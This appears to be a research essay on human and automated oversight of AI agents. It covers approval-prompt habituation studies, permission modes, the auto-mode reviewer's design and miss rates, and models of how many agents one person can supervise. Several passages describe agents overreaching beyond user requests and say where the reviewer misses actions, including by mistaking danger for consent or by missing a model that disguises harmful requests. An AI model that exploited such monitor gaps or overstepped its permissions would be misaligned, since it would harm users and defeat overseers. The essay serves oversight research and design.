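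Independent surveys suggest that indifference does not explain the whole result. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, so people can care about the code and still approve actions without looking closely.

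Developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who hadn't (70 against 43 per cent). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both their awareness of problems and their approval habits. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven types of action. These self-reports don't show how many dangerous commands developers let through, but they suggest that high stakes don't guarantee careful reading.

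Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found more mixed results. Of 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7 per cent said they read them carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of using an agent to save time. But 76.6 per cent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If so, they are sorting requests by apparent risk, which is a sensible response to having too many, but works only if dangerous requests look dangerous and users read enough to notice.

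Records of real work show a similar drift in how people review finished code. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents submitted to public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4 per cent in the last, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

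The reviewers might have learned, correctly, that the agents' work was good. Yu and colleagues think habit is the better explanation, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since reviewers usually need to comment less on a change they accept than on one they send back. Without a measure of whether the code improved, the records can't show whether reviewers became less vigilant or had good reason to trust the agents.

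### When the prompt leaves out the danger

An attentive approver can also fail because the prompt leaves out information they need. In 31 of the 290 reports about users' files, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested how much this matters by having 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies the raw invoices into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

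| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

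With only twelve decisions to make, people had little time to lose attention, and because half the requests were unsafe, they had no reason to expect a long run of harmless ones. They still approved over half the unsafe requests when they saw only a short description. Most of the improvement came from giving them the missing facts. The further gain from arranging those facts was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

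Better prompts also take more time and effort. At the typical speeds in the experiment, 50 decisions would take about 14 minutes with the short description and 28 with the consequences shown, and the volunteers rated the fuller prompts as considerably more demanding. If a company improved every prompt this way, more of its users might switch the prompts off.

Even with a fuller picture, people need the skill to interpret it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the automatic checks. They were judging finished work, not answering permission prompts, but their actions show where checking fails. In 65 of 71 attempts, participants did more than run the required check, but in only 40 did they examine a risk relevant to the task. They produced evidence that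 exposed the fault in 35 attempts and recognised it in 30. They fixed 28 of the faults, including two that they reached less directly.

Being busy was therefore a poor sign of effective oversight, and so was confidence. In 34 of the 43 attempts where the fault survived, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skill helped. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the faults, and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent. An obvious failure may also have made people briefly more attentive. They fixed half the hidden faults that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 in 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1 in 11 figure comes from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

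Watching an agent can narrow what people see. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs. When the result was plainly wrong, such as an extra item in the shopping cart, 70 per cent noticed and corrected it. Otherwise, they tended to accept the agent's choices. Their attention followed the agent's path through the page, and they noticed less of everything else on it.

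### A decision or a watching task?

People reject some of the actions an agent proposes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6 per cent of these overreaching actions and allowed 94.1 per cent of the actions the task required.

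Their answers varied with the action. Thirty of the 34 let the agent telephone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. The participants evidently minded the public post much more, though both actions went beyond the request. Each prompt described the action in plain language, gave the recipient or the amount of money, and concerned something an ordinary person has a view on. These were real decisions, because the user knew enough to choose and could reasonably have gone either way.

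Yan also tested a version in which a model let eight harmless actions through, so that people saw only ten prompts, seven of them for actions beyond the request. They blocked 53.9 per cent of those seven, no better than the people who had to answer all 18. But 18 prompts is not many, and removing harmless ones might make people stricter only when they would otherwise face hundreds.

The 59.6 per cent isn't directly comparable with the testers' 13.6 per cent, because the people, the actions and the proportion of bad requests all differed. Still, the two figures suggest that people read what they approve some of the time. Their task varies with the prompt. When an agent asks before each routine command, the right answer is almost always yes, and the approver's task is to notice the exception. Mackworth's subjects also had to notice exceptions, but they didn't have to press a button every time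 the pointer took an ordinary step.

An approval prompt of this kind is best understood as a watching task presented as a decision. Like other watching tasks, it fails because people stop paying attention, problems are rare, and people trust a system that usually works. Presenting it as a decision also does harm, because the software records approval from someone who may have seen nothing to decide.

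Requiring approval still gives a user who becomes suspicious time to look before the agent acts, which someone watching it run may not have. Classifying oversight by who acts reflects that advantage, but it groups a user who approves a plan with one who approves the fiftieth routine command. The evidence gives good reason to expect very different results from the two.

In the branch cleanup, thirty separate prompts would leave the user watching and clicking. A single prompt that listed all thirty branches, with who last worked on each and whether another copy exists, would give the user a decision to make. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is reasonable even given the results of its own experiment, as long as such a request looks different from the many before it.

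## Who watches in each permission mode of today's agents?

Anthropic uses the term "permission mode" for the setting that determines which actions an agent can take without asking, and who or what checks them. When Claude Code asked before nearly every command, the person answering the prompts was also the person most likely to notice trouble. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an automated reviewer. New interactive sessions now start with it switched on, so a user may go for hours without a prompt. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, offers similar choices through several separate settings. All these settings make it clear who approves actions, but it is harder to tell who is watching.

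### Prompts, plans and rules

In manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The user must approve each one but does not otherwise have to watch the agent.

Plan mode moves the decision earlier. The agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan, and it normally can't edit anything until the user approves. For the branch cleanup, the plan could list all thirty branches. The approval prompt also asks what should happen next, and its first option is to continue in auto mode. A user who picks that option has made one real decision about the branches, but no person then has the job of checking that the agent keeps to the plan. (The approval can even be an accident. Shift+Tab normally switches modes, but Anthropic warns that pressing it at this prompt approves the plan.)

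An allow rule permits a whole class of actions in advance, such as running a project's tests. Accept-edits mode is a ready-made set of such permissions that lets the agent change, move and delete files inside the project folder, and the user looks at the changes afterwards. "Don't ask" mode refuses anything that would have needed a prompt, so that an automated job never waits for a person. In all these cases, approval comes from a rule, and nobody in particular watches the actions it allows.

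### Sandboxes and bypassed checks

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses an agent's commands can reach. By default, Codex can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands without network access. It must ask before going beyond these limits. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

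Deleting branches on the team's server requires the network, so the agent would have to ask first. But it can do damage inside the sandbox without asking. Anthropic notes that a command in Claude Code's sandbox can still delete the folder the user is working in. A sandbox is therefore not a monitor, though it reduces how much anyone needs to watch.

Users can also switch the checks off. Claude Code's bypass mode runs nearly everything immediately, but users first see a warning and are asked to accept responsibility for what the agent does unchecked. Anthropic recommends this mode only in isolated environments. According to OpenAI, the equivalent mode in Codex, full access, removes both the sandbox and the prompts.

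Even bypass mode keeps a check on commands that would delete something like the user's whole home directory. In a terminal, the user sees a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code refuses the command if nobody answers. This reverses level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where silence lets the action go ahead. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code stops asking and refuses such commands immediately. The design suits a mode in which the user has probably walked away, but it covers only certain file-deletion commands, so the git command that removes branches from a server would still run.

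### How the automated reviewer works

In auto mode, a second AI model takes over most of the approving. Anthropic's documentation and its earlier engineering account describe the following sequence, leaving aside some exceptions:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow rule lets the action through. Claude Code suspends rules so broad that they would permit almost any program.
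2. Tools on a fixed allowlist, such as those for reading and searching files, run immediately because they can't change anything.
3. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, since the user can inspect them later through version control. Git's internal records and the agent's own settings don't get this treatment.
4. Everything else goes to a fast filter. The reviewing model answers yes or no, without reasoning, under an instruction to err towards blocking.
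5. If the filter flags the action, the model examines the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. This slower second check clears most of the false alarms.
6. If the second check also goes against the action, Claude Code blocks it and gives the agent a reason. The agent then looks for a safer way to proceed.
7. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again.

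The branch deletion would reach step 4. The user has to name both the action and the branches to allow it, because general permission to delete things doesn't lift the block.

Step 6 sends the alarm to the agent that caused it, whereas a level 3 car alerts the person in the driving seat. Codex's automated reviewer, Auto-review, works similarly to Claude Code's. In Trębacz and colleagues' sample, it examined the 720 actions that went beyond the sandbox and refused 7. The agent found another route after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3, so the user heard about 3 actions instead of 720.

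Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built something closer to the car's arrangement. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how a small model approved the routine 90 per cent of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person over a messaging service. This kept somebody informed, but it also kept the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove. The engineer dropped the project when auto mode came out.

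The return to the user in step 7 depends on repetition, not severity, so an attempt to erase a database counts the same as a harmless command that the reviewer misjudged. The user also takes back only the job of approving commands. A person who hasn't looked at the session for two hours has to judge the next command without knowing what led to it, and may be unable to repair anything.

An unattended run started by a script may have nobody to return to. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. It now skips the blocked action and continues. Codex is stricter and stops the agent's current stretch of work after 3 refusals in a row, or 10 among the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

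When an agent hands part of its task to another agent, the first agent's instructions appear where a user's request would normally be, so everything the second agent does could look authorised. Claude Code's reviewer therefore checks the task before the handover. It also checks the second agent's actions when the work is finished, but by then it can only attach a warning to the report.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

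In March 2026, Anthropic published results for 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. The fast filter alone flagged 8.5 per cent of the ordinary actions. Adding the second check cut this to 0.4 per cent, or about 40 actions. But the second check also cleared some actions that the filter had correctly flagged, so the share of overreaching actions missed rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

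Seventeen per cent of 52 is only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The figures also come from an older version of the reviewer. Anthropic has changed the default model and added rules since March.

Adding the second check raises sensitivity (*d′* in signal detection theory) from about 2.9 for the filter alone to 3.6 for the two stages together, on the same assumptions as in the earlier worked example. The second check is better than the filter at separating dangerous actions from safe ones, and it also has a higher threshold for blocking. Among 1,000 actions of which 2 are dangerous, the two stages together would on average stop about 4 safe actions and 1.7 dangerous ones. The strict human watcher in the earlier example raised about 5 false alarms and caught 1.1 dangerous actions.

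In a long session, false alarms alone could use up the allowance of 20 blocks. At a rate of 0.4 per cent, this would take about 5,000 ordinary actions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the version history on the server. The reviewer could make the same mistake in the branch cleanup if the user had approved one deletion earlier in the day. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

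Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise bypass all checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who approve every action carefully. The second group may be small, since the testers in Anthropic's later experiment blocked few dangerous commands.

### Judging actions more than the environment

Claude Code's reviewer doesn't receive the results of tool calls, so it judges the agent's actions more than the environment. A separate filter checks those results, but only for planted instructions. Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer did worse on overreaching actions when it received both the explanations and the tool results. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it received only the tool calls, but it then blocked things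 that users had plainly asked for. More information doesn't always help this kind of reviewer, though a person checking the branch deletion would want to see the branches.

Anthropic has since given the reviewer a few facts about the environment. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks for any and shows the reviewer the result. According to Anthropic, it also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted. These additions help with dangers the designers anticipated, but the check for unsaved work covers only the user's own copy of the project, so it wouldn't reveal that a colleague was still using a branch on the server.

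Codex's reviewer gets more information, including relevant tool results and the agent's visible updates. It can also run its own read-only checks, although OpenAI says it rarely does. In principle, it could check who last worked on a branch before allowing the deletion. But it examines only requests to cross a boundary, so it never sees what happens inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues also warn against relying on it to catch a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless. They recommend monitoring the agent's reasoning separately to catch this.

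### When the user had to keep watching

OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent released in January 2025, had a "watch mode" that required the user to be present on some sensitive sites, such as email. The agent paused when the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) shows that the user could then choose "Keep paused" or "Monitor task".

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the same feature in Operator's successor. Once the agent used a signed-in email or bank account in its visual browser, the user had to supervise the rest of the task. OpenAI also built a similar pause into its web browser, Atlas, on sites such as those of financial institutions.

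Watch mode gave the user a role like a level 2 driver's and enforced it with software. Like the cameras that track drivers' eyes, the software could detect that the user had turned away but not whether they were paying attention.

The products that had watch mode have been discontinued. ChatGPT agent is no longer available, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, and Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser* gave 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced the replacement, ChatGPT Work, which can spend hours on a project and run scheduled tasks while the user is away.

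ChatGPT Work has a browser that runs on a remote computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that a task can continue after the user closes their own computer, but pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or confirmation. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reports that the browser has been able to sign in to websites since 25 August and stays signed in afterwards. Watch mode used to apply to signed-in accounts. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that it might revisit the requirement that users watch, which would be hard to keep for a browser designed to work while its user is elsewhere.

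The user's job has therefore changed from monitoring to receptivity, which works only if the agent asks at the right moments. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, Operator asked for confirmation in 92 per cent of the cases where it should have. ChatGPT agent scored 91 per cent, which OpenAI considered an underestimate, and 100 per cent for financial transactions. Newer models may well do better. Still, a user in watch mode had some chance of catching an email that the agent was about to send without asking, which a user whose laptop is closed cannot do.

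Operator made 13 errors when OpenAI tested it on 100 everyday tasks without safeguards. Five were severe or hard to reverse, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

### Background work and the morning after

Programmers increasingly start an agent and check the result when it finishes. The Nuro engineer started one at 10 pm one evening, and it ran until 5 am and produced three pull requests. During the day he runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Vorwerck that employees no longer "have to monitor their agents for hours on end". Anthropic published these accounts to promote auto mode, so they show that people work this way but not how well it usually works.

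Reviewing finished work can still prevent some harm. A pull request doesn't change the shared code until someone accepts it, so the engineer who reads it in the morning can reject the change. But anything else the agent did overnight has already taken effect. If it deleted thirty branches to tidy up before starting, the deletions wouldn't appear in the pull request, which contains only changes to files.

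People who review finished work may also check too little of it. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a guide for programmers, Osmani (2026) warns of "summary substitution", in which people accept the agent's own summary instead of reviewing the work. Osmani recommends that the agent provide the evidence a manual review would use, such as the changes themselves, test results and logs.

People switch modes depending on the task. An engineer at the software company Gusto uses auto mode for most work but checks each tool call by hand when an agent is working on live systems. The Nuro engineer returns to manual review when the agent comments on colleagues' code. A useful classification therefore has to describe a particular task, since the same person and agent can have several oversight arrangements in one day.

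### The modes side by side

The table shows who has each job once the user has set the goal. "Nobody" means the design assigns the job to no one, though a conscientious user might still do it.

| Arrangement | Who executes? | Who approves? | Who watches? | Who takes over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for each action | Agent | User | Nobody, though prompts draw the user's attention | User |
| Plan approval | Agent | User, once for the whole plan | Depends on the mode that follows | User |
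| Allow rules | Agent | A rule set earlier | Nobody | User, on finding a problem |
| Sandbox | Agent | Nobody inside the boundary; user or second model beyond it | Nobody inside the boundary | User, on finding a problem |
| Bypassed checks | Agent | Nobody, apart from a few drastic deletions | Nobody | User, on finding a problem |
| Automated review | Agent | Second model, for riskier actions | Second model, for those actions but little of the environment | User, after repeated blocks; nobody in some unattended runs |
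| Watch mode (2025) | Agent | User, for consequential actions | User, or the work pauses | User |
| Background work, reviewed on completion | Agent | Rules or second model; sometimes the user | Second model or nobody | User, when the agent asks or after it finishes |

The column for who executes has the same entry in every row, so it can't help to tell these arrangements apart.

Bypassed checks and automated review are similar in what the user does. In both, the user sets the goal, approves almost nothing and can interrupt, so Baum and Laux would call the user a switch in both cases. Sorting by who watches separates them, because a second model checks the riskier actions under automated review and nothing does when checks are bypassed. With checks bypassed, the vague request to clean up leads straight to the deletion of the branches, while the automated reviewer should block it.

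Someone who prefers to sort by action can reply that the second model is an approver, and the table's approval column does separate the two modes. This reply works for a scheme that counts software among the approvers, but not for one that records only the user's role, such as Feng and colleagues' five-role scheme.

Sorting by who watches has a weakness here too, because it would count automated review as having a watcher even though Claude Code's reviewer sees little of what the agent affects. The category should include a note on what the watcher can see.

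### Who watches the reviewer?

OpenAI tracks how often its reviewer approves and refuses actions, how much delay it adds, how often users override it and which commands it flags most. These figures are good for detecting a reviewer that is too strict, because users complain or override it when it blocks their work, but much worse for detecting one that approves actions it should have refused. Users don't override approvals, so a bad one may go unnoticed until a colleague finds that a branch is missing.

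A company can measure the reviewer's misses only if somebody else caught them. Anthropic took its 52 overreaching actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or where it had been flagged afterwards, so the sample excluded actions that everyone overlooked. The later experiment with testers suggested that the reviewer is also more likely to miss commands that people miss, so the true miss rate may be higher than 17 per cent.

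This source of evidence may also shrink, because auto mode is now the default for Claude Code inside Anthropic, so employees have fewer prompts to refuse. OpenAI used invented cases instead, and its reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of the overreaching actions among them. Invented cases don't depend on a person noticing the original mistake, but they mostly test for dangers somebody has already imagined.

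A watcher should also be independent of what it watches. Trębacz and colleagues argue for a separate reviewer because an agent under pressure to finish its task may treat an approval rule as an obstacle. Their reviewer only decides whether an action should run. But it is itself a Codex agent, and Claude Code's reviewer is another Claude model. If the default reviewing model is unavailable, Claude Code may use the same model that is doing the work. Giving the reviewer separate instructions removes the pressure to finish, but two copies of one model could easily misunderstand something in the same way.

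Claude Code sensibly refuses an action when the server that reviews actions returns no verdict. A wrong verdict is harder to guard against because it looks the same as a correct one.

Users can't always overrule the reviewer. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. In Claude Code, the reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, and a user who wants to do so must leave auto mode or run the command personally. These limits protect a company from careless employees, but they also mean that whoever writes the policy oversees the user as well as the agent.

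### What users can see of an agent's steps

When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude Code notifies the user and adds the action to a list of recent blocks. As the reason, it usually gives only the name of the rule involved. If the reviewer allows a dangerous action, the user gets no notice, and the action appears among the other steps in the session's transcript, though the reviewer's default rules forbid the agent to alter that transcript. Codex keeps transcripts of its reviews on the user's computer, so a team could go back through the approvals as well as the refusals.

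What users and their employers can see depends on the product. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* recorded that users could see the agent's reasoning and a trace of its actions, and could stop it at any time. Their employers saw less, because OpenAI's compliance logs covered conversations but not the agent's individual actions. OpenAI says the logs for ChatGPT Work include both conversations and actions. Its desktop app also has a built-in browser in which the user can follow the agent from page to page.

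Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers, guides and other documents about agents to see which controls they clearly described. Of these, 37 clearly described records for monitoring, 6 the points at which someone could intervene, 4 a check on the work that was independent of the agent, and 2 how to recover from a mistake. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, so the sample isn't representative, and a product may have controls that its makers don't describe. Still, a team choosing an agent from such documents could often learn that it would have a record of the branch deletion, but seldom who could have stopped the deletion or how to get the branches back.

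## How many agents can one person watch, and what does the job require?

An agent's records help only if somebody has time to read them, and one person may be running several agents at once. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) says that agents shift oversight from giving commands to allocating attention. In the 1950s, engineers measured how people divide their attention among instrument dials, and engineers later made similar calculations for people running several robots. Their methods give a rough number of agents per person, but the number depends heavily on whether the person has to watch the agents or only answer them.

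### How often does a person need to look?

Eyes can fix on only one place at a time. Senders (1964), in *The Human Operator as a Monitor and Controller of Multidegree of Freedom*, concluded that an operator with many instruments has to attend to them one after another. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, then used a result from communication theory to work out how often the operator needs to look at each instrument. If a signal contains no fluctuation faster than *W* cycles per second, 2*W* evenly spaced readings per second are enough to reconstruct it. A needle whose fastest full cycle takes ten seconds therefore needs a reading every five seconds.

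A look at a dial took about 0.4 seconds on average, including the move from the previous dial, so a person can manage about 2.5 looks a second. If monitoring all the dials takes more looks than that, the person will miss something, however hard they try.

To test the theory, Senders and colleagues had high-school students watch six dials that together needed 2.4 looks a second, almost a full load. The students pressed a switch whenever a needle passed a limit, while a camera filmed their eyes. They looked at faster dials more often, but the differences were smaller than predicted. After a correction for repeated looks at the same dial, the slowest dial got a look about every 4.5 seconds, although one every 17 seconds would have been enough, and the fastest dial got slightly fewer looks than it needed.

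Senders and colleagues suggest that people forget a reading and look again to refresh their memory, which the theory had left out. The signals were also somewhat predictable, and people looked at them differently in a later experiment that used random signals. These figures come from only three students, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

An equipment fault stopped one student's fastest dial. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 5 times in the fourth and not at all in the tenth, and looked at the other dials more often instead. This was a sensible use of her time, but if the dial had started moving again in the eleventh minute, she would probably have been slow to notice. Someone watching six agents is likewise likely to stop checking one that has been quiet all morning, and to be slow to notice if it becomes active again.

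Most people who monitor something only need to know when it passes a limit, and in that case the right time for the next look depends on the last reading. Suppose a quantity varies around an average of zero with standard deviation *σ*, and readings a given time apart have a correlation of *ρ*. After a reading of *Y*, the best forecast of the later reading is *ρY*, and the forecast error has a standard deviation of *σ*√(1 − *ρ*²). The person should look again when *ρY* + *nσ*√(1 − *ρ*²) reaches the limit, where *n* depends on how much risk the person accepts.

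For example, an engineer might watch a server's error rate, with a limit 1.6 standard deviations above the average. The correlation between readings decays exponentially, falling to 0.37 after ten minutes, and the engineer accepts a risk of about 2 per cent (*n* = 2) that the rate is over the limit. If the last reading was average, the engineer can wait 5.1 minutes before looking again. If it was halfway to the limit, the engineer should look again after 1.1 minutes. A fixed interval would be too long in the second case or needlessly short in the first.

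This reasoning suits quantities that drift, such as an agent's spending or a server's error rate, but not sudden events such as the deletion of a branch. The list of branches can stay the same for an hour and then lose thirty entries in a second, and earlier checks would not have revealed the danger. For such events, the time between checks has to depend on how long the damage stays repairable.

### Six agents or three?

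Robotics researchers used the same limit on attention to estimate how many machines one person can run. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time (*N*) as how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its user stops attending to it, and interaction effort (*I*) as roughly the time the user needs to get it going again. The robot therefore takes up a share *I*/(*N* + *I*) of the user's time. The number of robots one person can run, which they call fan-out, is the inverse, (*N* + *I*)/*I*.

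Suppose an agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of its user's attention. It takes up 4 minutes in every 24, so one person can serve six such agents.

Suppose the person must also check each agent for 1 minute in every 5 while it works alone. That adds 4 minutes, so each agent takes 8 minutes in every 24 and the person can serve only three, even though the agents are the same and ask for help just as often. The next table varies how much the person watches.

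| Watching while the agent works alone | Minutes of attention in every 24 | Agents per person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 |
| 1 minute in 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 minute in 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 1 minute in 2 | 14 | 1.7 |
| All the time | 24 | 1 |

A company with 60 agents would need 10 people to answer requests, or 20 if they also checked each agent every five minutes. If it hires 10 and tells them to do both, they won't have enough time. Classifying oversight by who acts would not reveal this shortage, because the people answer the same requests either way. Classifying it by who monitors would show that someone has to watch, but not how often.

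The extra ten people add less protection than it may seem. Suppose a mistaken deletion must be repaired within two minutes, or an automated build fails and other people's work stops. If the person looks for one minute in every five, a deletion at a random moment has a 20 per cent chance of happening during a look and a 40 per cent chance of happening in the two minutes before one. The person would therefore be in time in 60 per cent of cases, provided they recognised the mistake. Far fewer looks would be enough if the deletion could be repaired within an hour, but if the damage were immediately permanent, the person could only limit any further harm.

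### How long can an agent be left alone?

Neglect time, which is 20 minutes in the example, is easy to overestimate. Olsen and Goodrich found that users often stepped in before a robot stopped or asked for help. A robot might be moving quickly towards its target but into a dead end. Its own performance measure would be high, although the user could see that it would have to come back out. An agent that deletes branches at a steady pace would look equally successful until a colleague complained.

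They suggest measuring neglect time from actual use instead, as the time between one instruction and either the next instruction or a fall in performance. This catches problems the robot doesn't detect, but it makes the result depend on the user, because people who distrust a robot intervene sooner. A nervous user would make an agent seem to need more attention than it does, and a complacent user would make it seem to need less. Neglect time also rises if the robot moves more slowly, so a longer neglect time doesn't always mean a better robot.

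Benchmarks can mislead in a similar way. Researchers often describe an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that this isn't how long an agent can safely be left unattended. An agent with an eight-hour horizon might get through an eight-hour task in twenty minutes, fail half the time, and cause damage in the first thirty seconds.

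### Waiting and catching up

The limit of six agents per person also depends on the agents needing help one at a time. In practice, two may need it at once, and one has to wait. If the 20 and 4 minutes are averages of times that vary at random (exponentially, as a standard queueing model assumes), an agent that needs help waits nearly 6 minutes on average. About four of the six agents are then working on average, instead of the five that the simple sum gives. With three agents per person and no watching, the average wait falls to about a minute and a half.

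Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, centred their estimate of how many uncrewed aircraft one operator can control on the time aircraft spend waiting on the operator, because a long enough wait could make the whole system fail. Waiting comes from queues, from the time the operator spends dealing with each aircraft, and from lost situation awareness, when the operator hasn't realised that an aircraft needs attention.

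This last kind of waiting persists even in highly automated systems. Cummings and Mitchell found that, when operators managed such a system by exception, this waiting cut their predicted capacity by 36 per cent compared with a model that left out waiting. The same cut would reduce six agents to just under four. The figure comes from an aircraft system and may not apply to software agents, but the cause probably does, because a person who deals only with exceptions still has to notice them.

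Like the 20 minutes, the 4 minutes of interaction effort can vary. Olsen and Goodrich divide this effort into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and telling it. They suspect that understanding the situation is the main limit on how many robots a person can run, however capable the robots are. This step also takes longer as the number of robots grows, because the user has more to remember and more to confuse. If running six agents raises the effort from 4 minutes to 6, the formula gives 4.3 agents, so one person could not run all six. In real systems, some robots have needed two or three operators each, while in others one operator has run 12 to 16 robots.

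Software could choose which agent the person looks at next, but each way of choosing can fail. Olsen and Goodrich compare the problem with a guard's security cameras. If the screen shows each camera in turn, a fast intruder can slip past between views. If it shows whichever camera detects the most movement, on a windy night it will show waving trees. A dashboard that ranked agents by how many errors they reported would have a similar problem. It would keep showing an agent with a broken network connection and never show one that was deleting a colleague's work without reporting any errors. Letting the user choose avoids this but takes more effort.

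### Driverless taxis and requests for help

A person who helps driverless taxis from an operations centre can have either kind of job. A remote assistant answers a car's requests and doesn't have to watch it between them, while a remote safety operator watches one car continuously and is ready to take control.

If a taxi hypothetically drives for two hours between requests and each request takes two minutes, the fan-out formula gives 61 taxis per assistant. A safety operator can watch only one, because a car that needs continuous attention has almost no neglect time. A company that moved from safety operators to assistants would need far fewer staff, almost entirely because they would no longer have to watch the cars.

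That is safe only if the car can detect when it needs help and stay safe while it waits, even when other cars need help too. Trouble on the road often affects many cars at once. If a power cut put out a city's traffic lights and ten taxis asked the same assistant for help, the last would wait 18 minutes, perhaps while blocking a junction. Averages from quiet days don't include such surges, so a company would need spare staff or a way to call them in.

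Agents that work in the background resemble the assisted taxis, since they carry on until they need help. Waiting for help usually causes fewer problems for an agent than for a taxi, which may block a road. But an agent is less likely to notice that something is wrong. A stuck taxi has stopped moving, whereas an agent that has misread "clean up old branches" meets no obstacle and has no reason to ask. The number of taxis one person can assist would therefore be a poor guide to how many agents one person can oversee, even if both asked for help equally often.

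### What a watcher has to know, see and control

Overseers need more than enough time. Passi and Singh hold that effective oversight of an agent has four components: adequate knowledge of what the system can and can't do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour and timely intervention when it fails. Timely intervention depends on the other three. They found that the makers of agents tend to provide ways to intervene, and sometimes ways to control the agent, but neglect knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

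Observing agents can take a long time even when the task is trivial. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. A user who read everything would have found the answer faster in an atlas. In the fan-out formula, that user would spend 30 minutes on an agent that had worked alone for perhaps a few minutes.

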